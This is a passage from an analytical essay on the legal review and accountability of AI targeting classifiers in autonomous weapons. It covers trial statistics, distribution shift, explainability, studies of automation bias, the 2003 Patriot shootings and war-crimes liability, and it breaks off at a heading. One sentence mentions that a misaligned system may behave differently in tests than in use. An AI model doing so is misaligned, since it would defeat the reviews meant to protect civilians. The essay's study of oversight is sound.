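Suppose the engineers fly the armed aircraft, with a dummy warhead, past 300 civilian vehicles in separate trials, and it dives on none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 1% this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. A weapon that attacks one civilian vehicle in a hundred would therefore get through 300 trials without a failure only about one time in twenty. Statisticians express this by saying that the failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. The upper limit after n trials without a failure is roughly 3 ÷ n:

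| Trials, all without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The engineers would then need about 470 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

If the aircraft's failure rate is at the 1% limit and it passes 200 civilian vehicles on one flight, it will attack two of them on average, and the chance that it attacks none is only 13%. Reviewers therefore have to compare the limit with the number of civilians the weapon will encounter.

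Reviewers should also ask how many versions the manufacturer tested. If twenty versions each have a failure rate of 1%, at least one will probably complete its 300 trials without a failure, and the manufacturer may submit that one in good faith.

The calculation requires independent trials, too. If all the frames from one flight show the same lorries in the same light, 300 video frames from ten flights could, in the worst case, count as only ten trials, and the limit would rise from 1% to 26%. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in use, which may not be true of a misaligned system.

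### When the field differs from the tests

Even 300 independent trials only support a conclusion about conditions like those in which they took place. The failure rate in use is an average over the conditions the weapon meets:

failure rate = sum over all conditions of (share of vehicles met in that condition × failure rate in that condition)

Suppose the aircraft attacks 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles on dry ground but 3 in 10 in snow, and the engineers carry out all their trials in summer. The chance that they see no failures is 74%. In January, 60% of the vehicles in the search area are standing in snow:

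0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 30% ≈ 18%

The actual failure rate is eighteen times the limit the engineers reported. Their arithmetic was correct, but they measured the rate on dry ground and someone used it as the rate for winter. This mismatch between test conditions and conditions of use is called distribution shift. More summer trials would have increased confidence in the wrong rate without correcting it.

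A few winter trials would have exposed a fault this large, but they are much less likely to expose smaller ones. If 30 of the 300 trials take place in snow and all succeed, the limit for snow is 9.5%, not 1%. A weapon that attacked 5% of civilian vehicles in snow would have a 21% chance of passing all 30 trials.

### Using explanations to choose tests

Testing every combination of conditions separately soon becomes impractical. Five kinds of terrain, five of weather, four levels of light, four seasons and three camera angles make 1,200 combinations, which would require 360,000 trials at 300 per combination. The list still omits camouflage netting, for instance, and any other condition nobody thought to include.

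Knowing which features the classifier uses can reduce this work. If heatmaps of its detections keep highlighting netting, the engineers can test launchers and lorries with and without it. They might find this:

| Vehicle | Share marked as launchers |
|---|---|
| Launcher under netting | 98% |
| Launcher without netting | 55% |
| Farm lorry under netting | 40% |
| Farm lorry without netting | 0.5% |

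The numbers are invented, but a lawyer could act on a result like this without understanding the network's arithmetic. Reviewers could forbid use near netting or send the classifier back for retraining. Kwik and Van Engers recommend doing this work during development because an army can still stop an unreliable weapon from entering service then.

The tests also check the explanation. If the heatmaps highlight netting but the classifier does not flag lorries under netting, the heatmaps were misleading, and the engineers have lost only some time. An explanation that leaves out an important feature does more damage. If the heatmaps highlighted only launch tubes, the engineers might spend their whole budget testing pipes, logs and ladders and never test the missing feature. Some test conditions should therefore be chosen without using the explanations, either at random or by a team whose job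 is to make the weapon fail.

### Updates and systems that keep learning

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Most states that conduct reviews accept that a modified weapon can count as "new". The ICRC quotes a Belgian officer who counts a weapon already in the arsenal as new if a modification alters its function. Buchan argues that a modified weapon needs a new review if the change is material. In his view, making a drone lighter and more fuel-efficient doesn't require one, but modifying software that defended a state's own network so that it pursues attackers into their networks does. He also thinks a state should conduct a new review when its legal obligations change.

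With neural networks, it is difficult to judge whether a change is material. Retraining may change every weight but barely affect the classifier's behaviour. An officer can also lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, which changes no weights but can greatly increase the number of farm lorries the classifier marks. A lower average error rate can hide new weaknesses. Suppose the old version wrongly marked five of 1,000 test lorries and the new version wrongly marks three, all of which the old version got right. The conditions that reviewers wrote for the old version may then no longer fit.

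A reasonable rule would therefore be based on the system's behaviour. After each update, the engineers would rerun the stored tests, list the cases where the old and new versions give different results, and send the lawyers any change that affects which people or objects the system marks or attacks. The ICRC sets a similar standard, requiring a new review whenever a change affects how an autonomous weapon selects or engages targets. Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Buchan thinks the law doesn't require continuous review, but for an army that receives monthly updates, reviewing the relevant changes may differ little from continuous review in practice.

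Some systems could keep learning during operations. Reviewers would have to foresee everything the weapon might encounter and learn, which is feasible only for the most tightly limited designs. Several lawyers have instead proposed repeated reviews after deployment. The objection is that Article 36 exists to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield, and a weapon that learned something dangerous between reviews could act on it before the next one.

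Repeated reviews can meet this objection if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and anything it could learn before the next review. That is possible only if the engineers limit what it can learn. They might let it learn to aim further ahead of a moving vehicle, which improves its performance of a task reviewers have already approved. They should not let it learn to strike closer to civilians than the review assumed, even if it would then hit more targets. Reviews also become harder to carry out when aircraft learn separately, because a hundred aircraft become a hundred different weapons that each need their own review.

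The ICRC considers weapons whose functioning can change after an attack has begun likely to be indiscriminate by nature. This seems right for a system that can change its own target criteria in flight, since test records would not describe how it functions when it strikes. Vestner and Borgesano (2025), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, look for guidance in reviews of cyber weapons, which also evolve.

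### What suppliers know and lawyers don't

The company that built a classifier may have years of performance data that the state reviewing it lacks, leaving the state to rely on a brochure and a demonstration. Goussac and Liivoja list several obstacles to sharing such information, including trade secrets, fear of liability, and security classification. Companies also increasingly provide military AI as a service that they keep updating, so the software may change after the legal review.

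The state has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when it can insist on seeing the test results, including the failures, and on advance notice of every update. Above all, it needs the right to run the software on its own images. It can then measure error rates without seeing the weights, so the supplier can protect its trade secrets and still allow a useful review. The state could also make RISE heatmaps this way, but not Grad-CAM heatmaps, which require access to the model's internals.

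Reviewers also have to understand the information they receive. Buchan says that they don't need to be technology experts but must have a "good grasp" of the system, including its training and test results. He would add engineers to the review committee or have the lawyers consult them. Lawyers can learn a good deal by asking what counted as a failure, how many of the trials were independent, who chose the test conditions, and which conditions nobody tested. If an engineer can't answer these questions, the lawyer doesn't have enough information to sign off on the system.

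### The Good Practices

Netta Goussac, Damian Copeland and four colleagues have been writing guidance for states titled *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*. Goussac and Liivoja previewed it in the 2025 Lieber Institute article, and no final text appears to have been published since. The preview offers observations on which the recommendations will be based, so the recommendations may be more specific.

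Copeland favours a functional approach, in which the state asks what a system does, whether international law regulates that function, and whether the system can perform it lawfully. This avoids an overly legalistic focus on whether a tool counts as a "weapon" or as "new". The classifier performs a regulated function when it separates launchers from civilian lorries, whether it displays the result on a screen or triggers a dive, so this approach would bring it under review in both roles. The approach is a recommended practice, and whether the treaty requires it remains open.

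The preview also treats reviews as part of the wider process of designing and buying equipment. A finding that the normal use of a system is unlawful should override any advice in favour of using it, but decision-makers can still reject a lawful system on other grounds. States that are speeding up procurement should decide in advance at which stages reviews will take place, so that they aren't skipped. States should also be open about how they conduct reviews, even if they keep the results secret.

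This is good advice on organisation, but it doesn't settle how many trials are enough or how much of a network's working a reviewer must understand. Governments haven't settled these questions either. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the UN body in Geneva that discusses autonomous weapons, agreed in 2023 that reviews should consider technical performance and intended use, according to the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*, but this wording sets no standard of proof.

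### Explanations, tests or both

Reviewers have to base approval on tests, because an explanation can show that a classifier relies on launch tubes but not how often it mistakes a stack of drainpipes for them. Whether tests are enough without an explanation depends on how reviewers write the conditions of approval.

Reviewers can forbid commanders to use the weapon in listed situations, or permit its use only in listed situations. For an opaque network, a list of permitted situations is safer, because unknown weaknesses are more likely to appear outside the list. Test statistics seem to support such a list directly. If the aircraft has passed 300 independent trials on dry farmland in daylight, reviewers can permit its use in those conditions.

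But the list has to include the conditions that matter. The lorries in those trials may all have stood in the open. If a farmer covers his lorry with netting to shade its load, it still meets the listed conditions of dry farmland and daylight. The test record would give a lawyer no reason to add "no netting" to the list. Someone has to suspect that netting matters, from experience or from evidence about what the network responds to.

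Tests may be enough where conditions are stable, as they are for a ship's gun at sea. For a weapon that selects vehicles among farms, reviewers should have test results and a tested account of which features the network relies on. The ICRC's demand for explainability is therefore justified for weapons of the second type, but too broad as a rule for all weapons. If the engineers can't supply such an account, the reviewers could still approve the system for areas from which the army has excluded civilians, or limit it again to suggesting targets on an officer's screen, so that a person can check for farmers.

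## Do explanations improve the decisions of operators?

Limiting the classifier to suggestions on an officer's screen protects farmers only if the officer catches its mistakes. Many legal arguments for explainability assume that officers who see a system's reasons will catch more of its mistakes. Experiments testing this assumption, mostly with civilians doing harmless tasks, have had mixed results.

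### What DARPA's programme found

DARPA presented its explainable AI (XAI) programme to prospective researchers in 2016. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) described its aims from the user's point of view, which included knowing when the system will fail and when to trust it. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha wanted systems that users could understand and "appropriately" trust.

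By 2021, some 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's user studies, most of them without supervision. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases, although the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. In one study, radiologists became better at predicting whether an algorithm would diagnose a collapsed lung than at diagnosing the condition themselves. An officer could similarly learn what the launcher classifier will flag without becoming any better at recognising launchers.

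The clearest success comes from *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021). The researchers asked experienced players of the computer game StarCraft II to defend a base with two squads of marines, one of which they could hand over to an AI. The AI was rigged to fail in about a third of the attacks, for example whenever there was an enemy in the bottom-left quarter of the map and an odd number of marines. Players then studied recordings of the AI's play, with an explanation of which factors had led to each action. Afterwards they made better choices about when to use the AI, and many lured enemies out of the quarter that triggered the fault. The researchers found no significant improvement before the players had seen the explanations.

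The conditions were unusually favourable because the fault followed a simple rule and an experimenter guided the players through the explanations, having them read some aloud. An earlier, more complicated version of the game had failed because nobody could explain the AI's behaviour adequately in about an hour. Even in the simpler version, some players rejected correct explanations because they thought no human would fail in that way. An officer who expects a classifier to make a tired sentry's mistakes might likewise dismiss an accurate warning about netting.

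Druce and colleagues also trained a network to play the arcade game Amidar. It played well until they changed small details of the board. It had memorised good moves for familiar positions and had no general strategy that they could explain. The most useful explanation of such a system is a warning not to use it in unfamiliar situations.

### Appropriate trust and more trust

Trust is appropriate when people rely on a system as much as its performance justifies. Relying on it too much is called automation bias, and relying on it too little is called algorithm aversion. A persuasive explanation can both reduce algorithm aversion and increase automation bias.

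Suppose the launcher classifier flags 100 vehicles, of which 80 are launchers. One officer sees only the scores, and another also sees explanations. In this invented example, the explanations make the second officer readier to accept every flag:

| | Scores only | Scores and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers accepted, of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Other vehicles accepted, of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 64 + 12 = 76 | 72 + 4 = 76 |

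A survey would show that the second officer trusts the system more, and an accuracy test would show no difference between the two officers. But the second officer has approved attacks on twice as many vehicles that are not launchers. An accuracy score counts missing a launcher and attacking a farm lorry as equal errors, but the law treats them very differently.

Researchers can separate the two effects by recording what people decide before and after they see the AI's advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who monitor drones for intrusions, measures how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer despite incorrect advice. A good explanation raises at least one of these rates without lowering the other.

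Writers disagree about which mistake the crew of the *Vincennes* made. Wood blames the crew's excessive trust in the Aegis system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected this identification. The US Navy's investigation supports them in one respect, because the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. An explanation designed to make the crew more sceptical of the system would not have addressed that error.

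### Explanations that made wrong advice more convincing

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) reports the best-known experiment on this question, in which 1,626 people recruited online took part in three tasks. In two, they judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and in the third they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short argument.

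For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in the other tasks either. Even explanations written by one of the researchers brought no significant improvement.

The averages combined two opposite effects. An explanation of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but made them less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. This supports Wood's prediction that explanations will cause overconfidence. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people usually judged correctly on their own, and the researchers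 suggest that seeing obvious errors taught participants to rely on the AI less.

Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's accuracy, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI alone had usually outperformed people working with it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that makes people defer to a much better system will raise their accuracy, so such results are weak evidence of whether explanations help an officer whose job is to catch the system's errors.

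Sorting beer reviews differs from making decisions in war, and some of the differences probably made the task easier. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, whereas officers may never find out what a missile hit and so have less opportunity to learn when to distrust the software. For the reviews, participants also earned a little for each correct answer and a bonus for scores above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

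The damage also depends on how many of the recommendations are wrong. Suppose explanations make an officer 5 percentage points more likely to accept any flag. In the district where the classifier flags 90 launchers and 495 other vehicles, the officer will then approve four or five more launchers and about 25 more of the other vehicles.

### Experiments with soldiers and military tasks

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to targeting. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft whether it was friendly or hostile. They could change their answer after receiving advice that was randomly right or wrong, which the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

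People who knew little about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after seeing its advice. The rate was 25% among people with moderate knowledge and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge encourages automation bias, but these rates include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance more than bias. Horowitz and Kahn also didn't assign people's knowledge at random, so the result does not prove that a short course on AI would make officers rely on it more. It is still a good reason to test such a course before assuming that it protects against automation bias.

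Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and civilians did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

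The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the cadets also volunteered and took the test three years after the civilians. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, little better than guessing.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which it treats as algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But each cadet saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there were about 524 trials with any advice. The published count is 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include many trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change.

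Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to test results is sensible, but here the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The finding therefore shows that cadets respond to assurances about testing, so a false assurance from an army would mislead them.

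Neither aircraft experiment tested explanations. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) is the most relevant study that did. It built a detailed replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Adding explainable features reduced the aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations.

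This experiment is the best evidence that explanations affect how soldiers make targeting decisions, and it counts against the view that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests. But less aversion to the machine's recommendations improves decisions only if the recommendations people then accept are sound. Reluctance to approve a strike that would kill many civilians may be what the proportionality rule requires. An experiment also can't easily reproduce a war in which superiors count the targets, so this one doesn't refute the officers who described 20-second checks of Lavender's suggestions.

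### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and grew worse because of an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

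In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile flying straight towards their radar. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

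The board found several causes. The criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because it lost power. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats but not false alarms, and the rules for firing at anti-radiation missiles were not strict enough. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited access to the wider picture of air traffic. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

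An explanation of the symbol on the screen would probably not have saved the aircraft. It might have read, "Fast, descending towards the radar, no reply to identification query." This would have been true and matched the software's criteria, but it would also have described a fighter returning home with broken identification equipment. The crew could easily have taken the explanation as further reason to fire.

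A warning that the category was very broad and could include returning aircraft would have been more useful. But the crew needed it in training, because a minute was very little time to reconsider what the symbol meant. Even with the warning, they would have had to weigh the chance of a false alarm against their own lives. A working link to someone who knew where the Tornado was would have given them independent evidence. The case therefore supports telling operators about a weapon's weaknesses in advance, but offers little support for adding explanations to the screen.

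### When explanations help

An explanation takes time to read, and AI tools often reduce the time available for each decision. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. At a minute each, an officer would need almost ten hours to read explanations for the 585 flags in the district. The officer might use that time better by ordering more drone passes over fewer vehicles.

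Druce and colleagues avoided this problem by having players study explanations between games. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) found a similar trade-off. Showing people more about the situation reduced their over-reliance on the AI more than explanations did and gave them a better idea of its limits, but it made them slower.

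Explanations are also safer if the reader can check them against something else. The officer in HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's submarine example can zoom in on the harpoon, but nobody can check the claim that a vehicle "moves like a launcher" without knowing how launchers move. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to check whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim. They accepted some of its incorrect recommendations but caught most, and did better overall than reviewers without it. The study does not attribute this result to explanations. One likely reason is that reviewers can check many of the requirements in the case file.

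Explanations written by a language model don't necessarily improve decisions. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added analyses written by a language model to AI predictions of people's incomes and of whether offenders would reoffend. The analyses did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether people saw them all at once or one after another. A literature summary in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a finding on disinformation that written explanations could make non-experts more accurate overall but also led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

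Expertise matters because someone who cannot do the task has no basis for rejecting a plausible explanation. An officer who has identified hundreds of launchers may notice that the highlighted "tubes" are irrigation pipes, whereas the heatmap may only show a new recruit where to look. But experts can be too confident in their own judgment. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that people more often rely on AI too little than too much, although this varies considerably with context.

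Operators usually benefit most from knowing when the system is likely to be wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* also describes a 2019 experiment in which teams performed better once people understood an AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI had not improved. A confidence score can provide some of this information, but only if it falls when errors become more likely, and it may not do so in unfamiliar conditions.

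Designers have tried to counter over-reliance by also showing operators the case for the second most likely answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that such contrastive explanations reduce over-reliance but make people reject more correct advice. This trade-off may be good for targeting, since operators can often look again at a launcher they wrongly rejected, but it is less attractive for a crew defending itself against missiles.

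Listing the AI's alternative answers may not be enough to help people catch its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which the AI had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answer. An army could similarly ask an analyst what is under the netting before revealing that the classifier has marked a launcher. Requiring people to decide before they see the AI's advice can also reduce over-reliance, according to *Human-AI Complementarity*, though it takes longer and some people then defend their first answer.

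### A legal duty to give explanations

If the law only required armed forces to give operators explanations, an army could comply by putting a heatmap beside every score, even if the heatmaps led officers to approve more mistaken strikes. A requirement that operators be able to detect the system's likely errors would better serve the duty to verify targets in Article 57. Explanations would be one way to meet this requirement, along with error rates, independent evidence, training on known failures and enough time.

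An army could test whether its explanations work by showing officers a mixture of correct and incorrect flags, giving explanations to half of the officers, and imposing the time pressure of a real headquarters. The main result would be the share of incorrect flags that each group approved. The share of correct flags that each group rejected would be reported separately. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in wrong approvals from 40% to 30%, the army would need about 360 independent decisions on incorrect flags in each group. Incorrect flags should also be about as common in the test as they are in the field, because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

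The test should be part of the weapons review, because the reviewers may have approved the system on the assumption that a person will catch its mistakes. If officers with explanations approve more incorrect flags than officers without them, the army should take the explanations off the screen during operations, even if engineers and investigators still need them.

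## Establishing responsibility after an unlawful attack

Investigators need different evidence depending on whose responsibility is in question. A mistaken strike can make a state responsible. It can also make individuals guilty of war crimes, either as attackers or as superiors who failed to act.

| Who is responsible | What investigators or prosecutors must prove |
|---|---|
| The state | The attack was the state's own conduct and breached one of its international obligations |
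| The attacker, for a war crime | The person carried out an unlawful attack with the state of mind that the crime requires |
| A superior | Subordinates under the superior's effective control committed a crime, and the superior knew or should have known but did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it |

### The state

Suppose an army launches the armed aircraft that carries the launcher classifier, and the aircraft dives on a farm lorry and kills the driver. Attributing the attack to the state is simple, because the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001 treat the acts of a state's armed forces as acts of the state (Zigane, *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*). The government can't avoid responsibility by showing that no person chose the lorry, so nobody has to explain the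 network's output to attribute the attack.

Attribution is harder if an armed group used the aircraft with a foreign government's help. The International Court of Justice asks whether the government directed or enforced the violations. The ICTY asked only whether it had overall control of the group, for example by helping to plan its operations. Zigane prefers the ICTY's test for AI, partly because opaque algorithms make it extremely difficult to prove that a government directed a violation. But orders, payments and messages would usually be better evidence of the government's direction than anything inside the network.

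Proving the breach takes more work. The 2001 articles contain no general requirement of fault, so the required proof depends on which rule the state may have broken. For the duty to take precautions, investigators have to show that the army left out a feasible check. Test records may be enough, for instance if the army sent the aircraft out in January without having flown it over snow. An explanation is useful when the missing check is less obvious. If engineers find that the network responded to netting, investigators know to ask whether anyone had tested it on lorries under netting.

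Even a clear breach may have few consequences. Zigane notes that every state may invoke responsibility for breaches of the basic rules of IHL and respond with lawful measures, such as suspending exports of autonomous weapons or their components. Governments have been reluctant to do this because of their alliances and the arms trade.

### The attacker

Liability for war crimes depends heavily on what a person knew and intended. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors must generally prove both intent and knowledge. Foreseeing a possible harm and accepting the risk, a state of mind that lawyers call *dolus eventualis*, is not enough. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) recounts that the court confirmed this strict reading in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader.

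Additional Protocol I has a different threshold. It makes "wilful" attacks on civilians a grave breach, and the ICTY held in the Galić case that "wilful" includes recklessness but not negligence. The protocol also requires the attack to cause death or serious injury. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that the Rome Statute does not require this result, because it punishes the conduct of directing an attack at civilians. Whether a strike is a crime could therefore depend on which court hears the case.

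At the ICC, a mistake of fact excuses attackers if they therefore lacked the required intent or knowledge, even if the mistake was unreasonable. An officer who mistook a farm lorry for a launcher, after trusting a neural network's score that he should have checked, may have broken the rule on precautions without committing a crime that the ICC could punish. An explanation of why the network gave the lorry a high score is relevant to what the officer believed only alongside evidence of what he knew about the network.

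People can also learn of a mistake after launch. The Asser Institute describes an autonomous weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead targets a bus full of civilians, and asks whether failing to stop it is a war crime. According to Opinio Juris, the doctrine that treats a failure to act as committing the crime seems to cover only crimes that require a result, which would leave out the Rome Statute's crimes of unlawful attack. In such a case, investigators need to know when the operator saw the bus and whether the abort command still worked, but not why the weapon mistook the bus for a tank.

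### The superior

A commander's responsibility for the crimes of subordinates doesn't cover what a weapon does, because software cannot commit a crime. If the officer who approved the strike had no criminal intent, the superior cannot be responsible for a crime by that officer. The superior might still be directly responsible for ordering the unit to use a weapon that he knew could not distinguish lorries from launchers.

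Explanations of how a classifier works matter to a superior's responsibility mainly as a warning. Suppose that after one mistaken strike the engineers send headquarters a report showing that the classifier marks lorries under netting as targets. If officers go on approving such targets on the score alone, a superior who has read the report will find it difficult to claim ignorance of what they are doing. The duty to punish calls for an honest inquiry into the officers' conduct, which may not require an explanation of how the network works.

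### The responsibility gap

Many critics of autonomous weapons argue that opaque AI will cause deaths for which nobody can be blamed. A crime requires a guilty mind, and software has none. The people who built and launched the weapon did not choose the specific target, and because the software is opaque, they could not foresee that the weapon would select it. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) states the problem broadly enough to cover both weapons that act alone and people who rely on an algorithm's advice.

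The claim about foresight is the weak point, because a commander may be unable to foresee which lorry the aircraft will attack and still know that it will attack some. With a failure rate of 1% per vehicle, the aircraft has a more than 99% chance of attacking at least one of 500 civilian vehicles. Sending it over a busy district with that knowledge is at least reckless. A prosecutor could even argue that doing so meets the Rome Statute's mental element, because Article 30 covers consequences that a person knows will occur "in the ordinary course of events".

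The defence would reply that the commander aimed at launchers, and that any long bombing campaign is almost certain to include mistakes. This reply has some force, because if knowing that mistakes would happen were enough for guilt, commanding a large war would be a crime. But a commander who could have waited for a better weapon or chosen an emptier area has less excuse than one who faced the ordinary risks of war.

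*Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (Bo, 2021) examines the mental element for indiscriminate attacks by people who use semi-autonomous weapons or AI targeting support. The Asser Institute's summary reports that even *dolus eventualis* would often be too demanding a standard for convicting them, because working with machines changes the conditions in which people think and decide. An officer who has come to trust a system may never consider that it could be wrong, and so cannot have accepted that risk. A display that encourages automation bias could therefore also protect its users from prosecution.

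In a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, Bo (2025) nevertheless disputes that mistakes in war will always leave gaps in accountability, whether or not AI caused the mistakes. One way to narrow these gaps would be to make recklessness sufficient for the crime, as the ICTY's reading of "wilful" already does. That standard would cover a commander who suspected a fault and launched anyway, but still not an officer who sincerely trusted the system.

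The other common reply, that the state remains liable even if no individual is guilty, is correct as long as the state has breached an obligation. Crootof (2026) notes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that there is no war crime if nobody acted wilfully, and no state responsibility if there was no internationally wrongful act. She considers both standards appropriate, but together they leave a loophole for accidents.

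Some of the gap is therefore acceptable, because a gunner whose shell malfunctions for reasons nobody could have known should not go to prison. The gap is more troubling when an institution creates it by dividing up knowledge. If the engineers know about the netting, the analysts know how many farms there are, and the commander knows neither, nobody knows enough to be guilty. Armies could divide knowledge this way before they had AI, but software developed by several companies and updated every month makes it easier.

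### What a later explanation can prove

Suppose an officer approves a strike on a vehicle that the software scored 0.94, and the vehicle turns out to be a farm lorry under netting. The army's logs show the score, the software version and the time of approval. Engineers can generate an explanation of the score afterwards. The conditions of the review, training notes and screen recordings show what the officer had been told before the strike.

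Logs are the easiest of these to prepare in advance, and a proposal at the GGE would require armed forces to keep them. They have to cover more than the classifier because, as Kwik and Van Engers note, software for movement or fuel can determine how well the targeting software performs. If low fuel made the drone take a shorter route, for example, it may have filmed the lorry from an angle that raised the score. Kwik and Van Engers also mention that designers may add randomness to stop enemies from gaming a system. In that case, engineers who rerun the frame may get a different score unless the army stored the random numbers.

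In this example the army stored everything. Six months after the strike, the engineers rerun the frame and produce a heatmap that highlights the netting. To check it, they digitally remove the netting, and the score falls to 0.4. The explanation is correct, but its effect on the officer's case depends on what he knew:

| What the officer knew before the strike | Effect of the later explanation |
|---|---|
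| Nothing about netting, because nobody had discovered the fault, although he had made all feasible checks | Helps to excuse him, because the fault was hidden |
| Nothing about netting, because the engineers had found the fault but not passed on a warning | Helps to excuse him and counts against the state |
| The classifier marks many lorries under netting, and there was netting in the frame | Helps to convict him, because a fault he knew about produced the score |
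| A warning had appeared on the screen, but he closed it unread | May support a charge of recklessness, but is weak evidence of knowledge |

The strength of the case in the third row depends on how much the officer knew. Suppose 10 launchers and 990 lorries in the area are under netting, and the classifier flags 98% of the launchers and 40% of the lorries. It will flag about 10 launchers and 396 lorries, so nearly 98% of the flagged vehicles are lorries. If the officer knew these figures and had no other evidence, he knew he was almost certainly attacking a civilian. If he knew only that the classifier was "sometimes" wrong about netting, the ICC would probably find that he lacked the necessary knowledge.

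Even a correct explanation of an AI system's output can mislead a court. For example, a heatmap might mark in bright red the netting that led the system to misidentify a target. The mistake then looks obvious, but the officer saw the image without the colours. Judges should therefore look at the original screen before the explanation. They can use the log to establish what was on that screen and for how long, but not whether the officer read it.

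### The school in Minab

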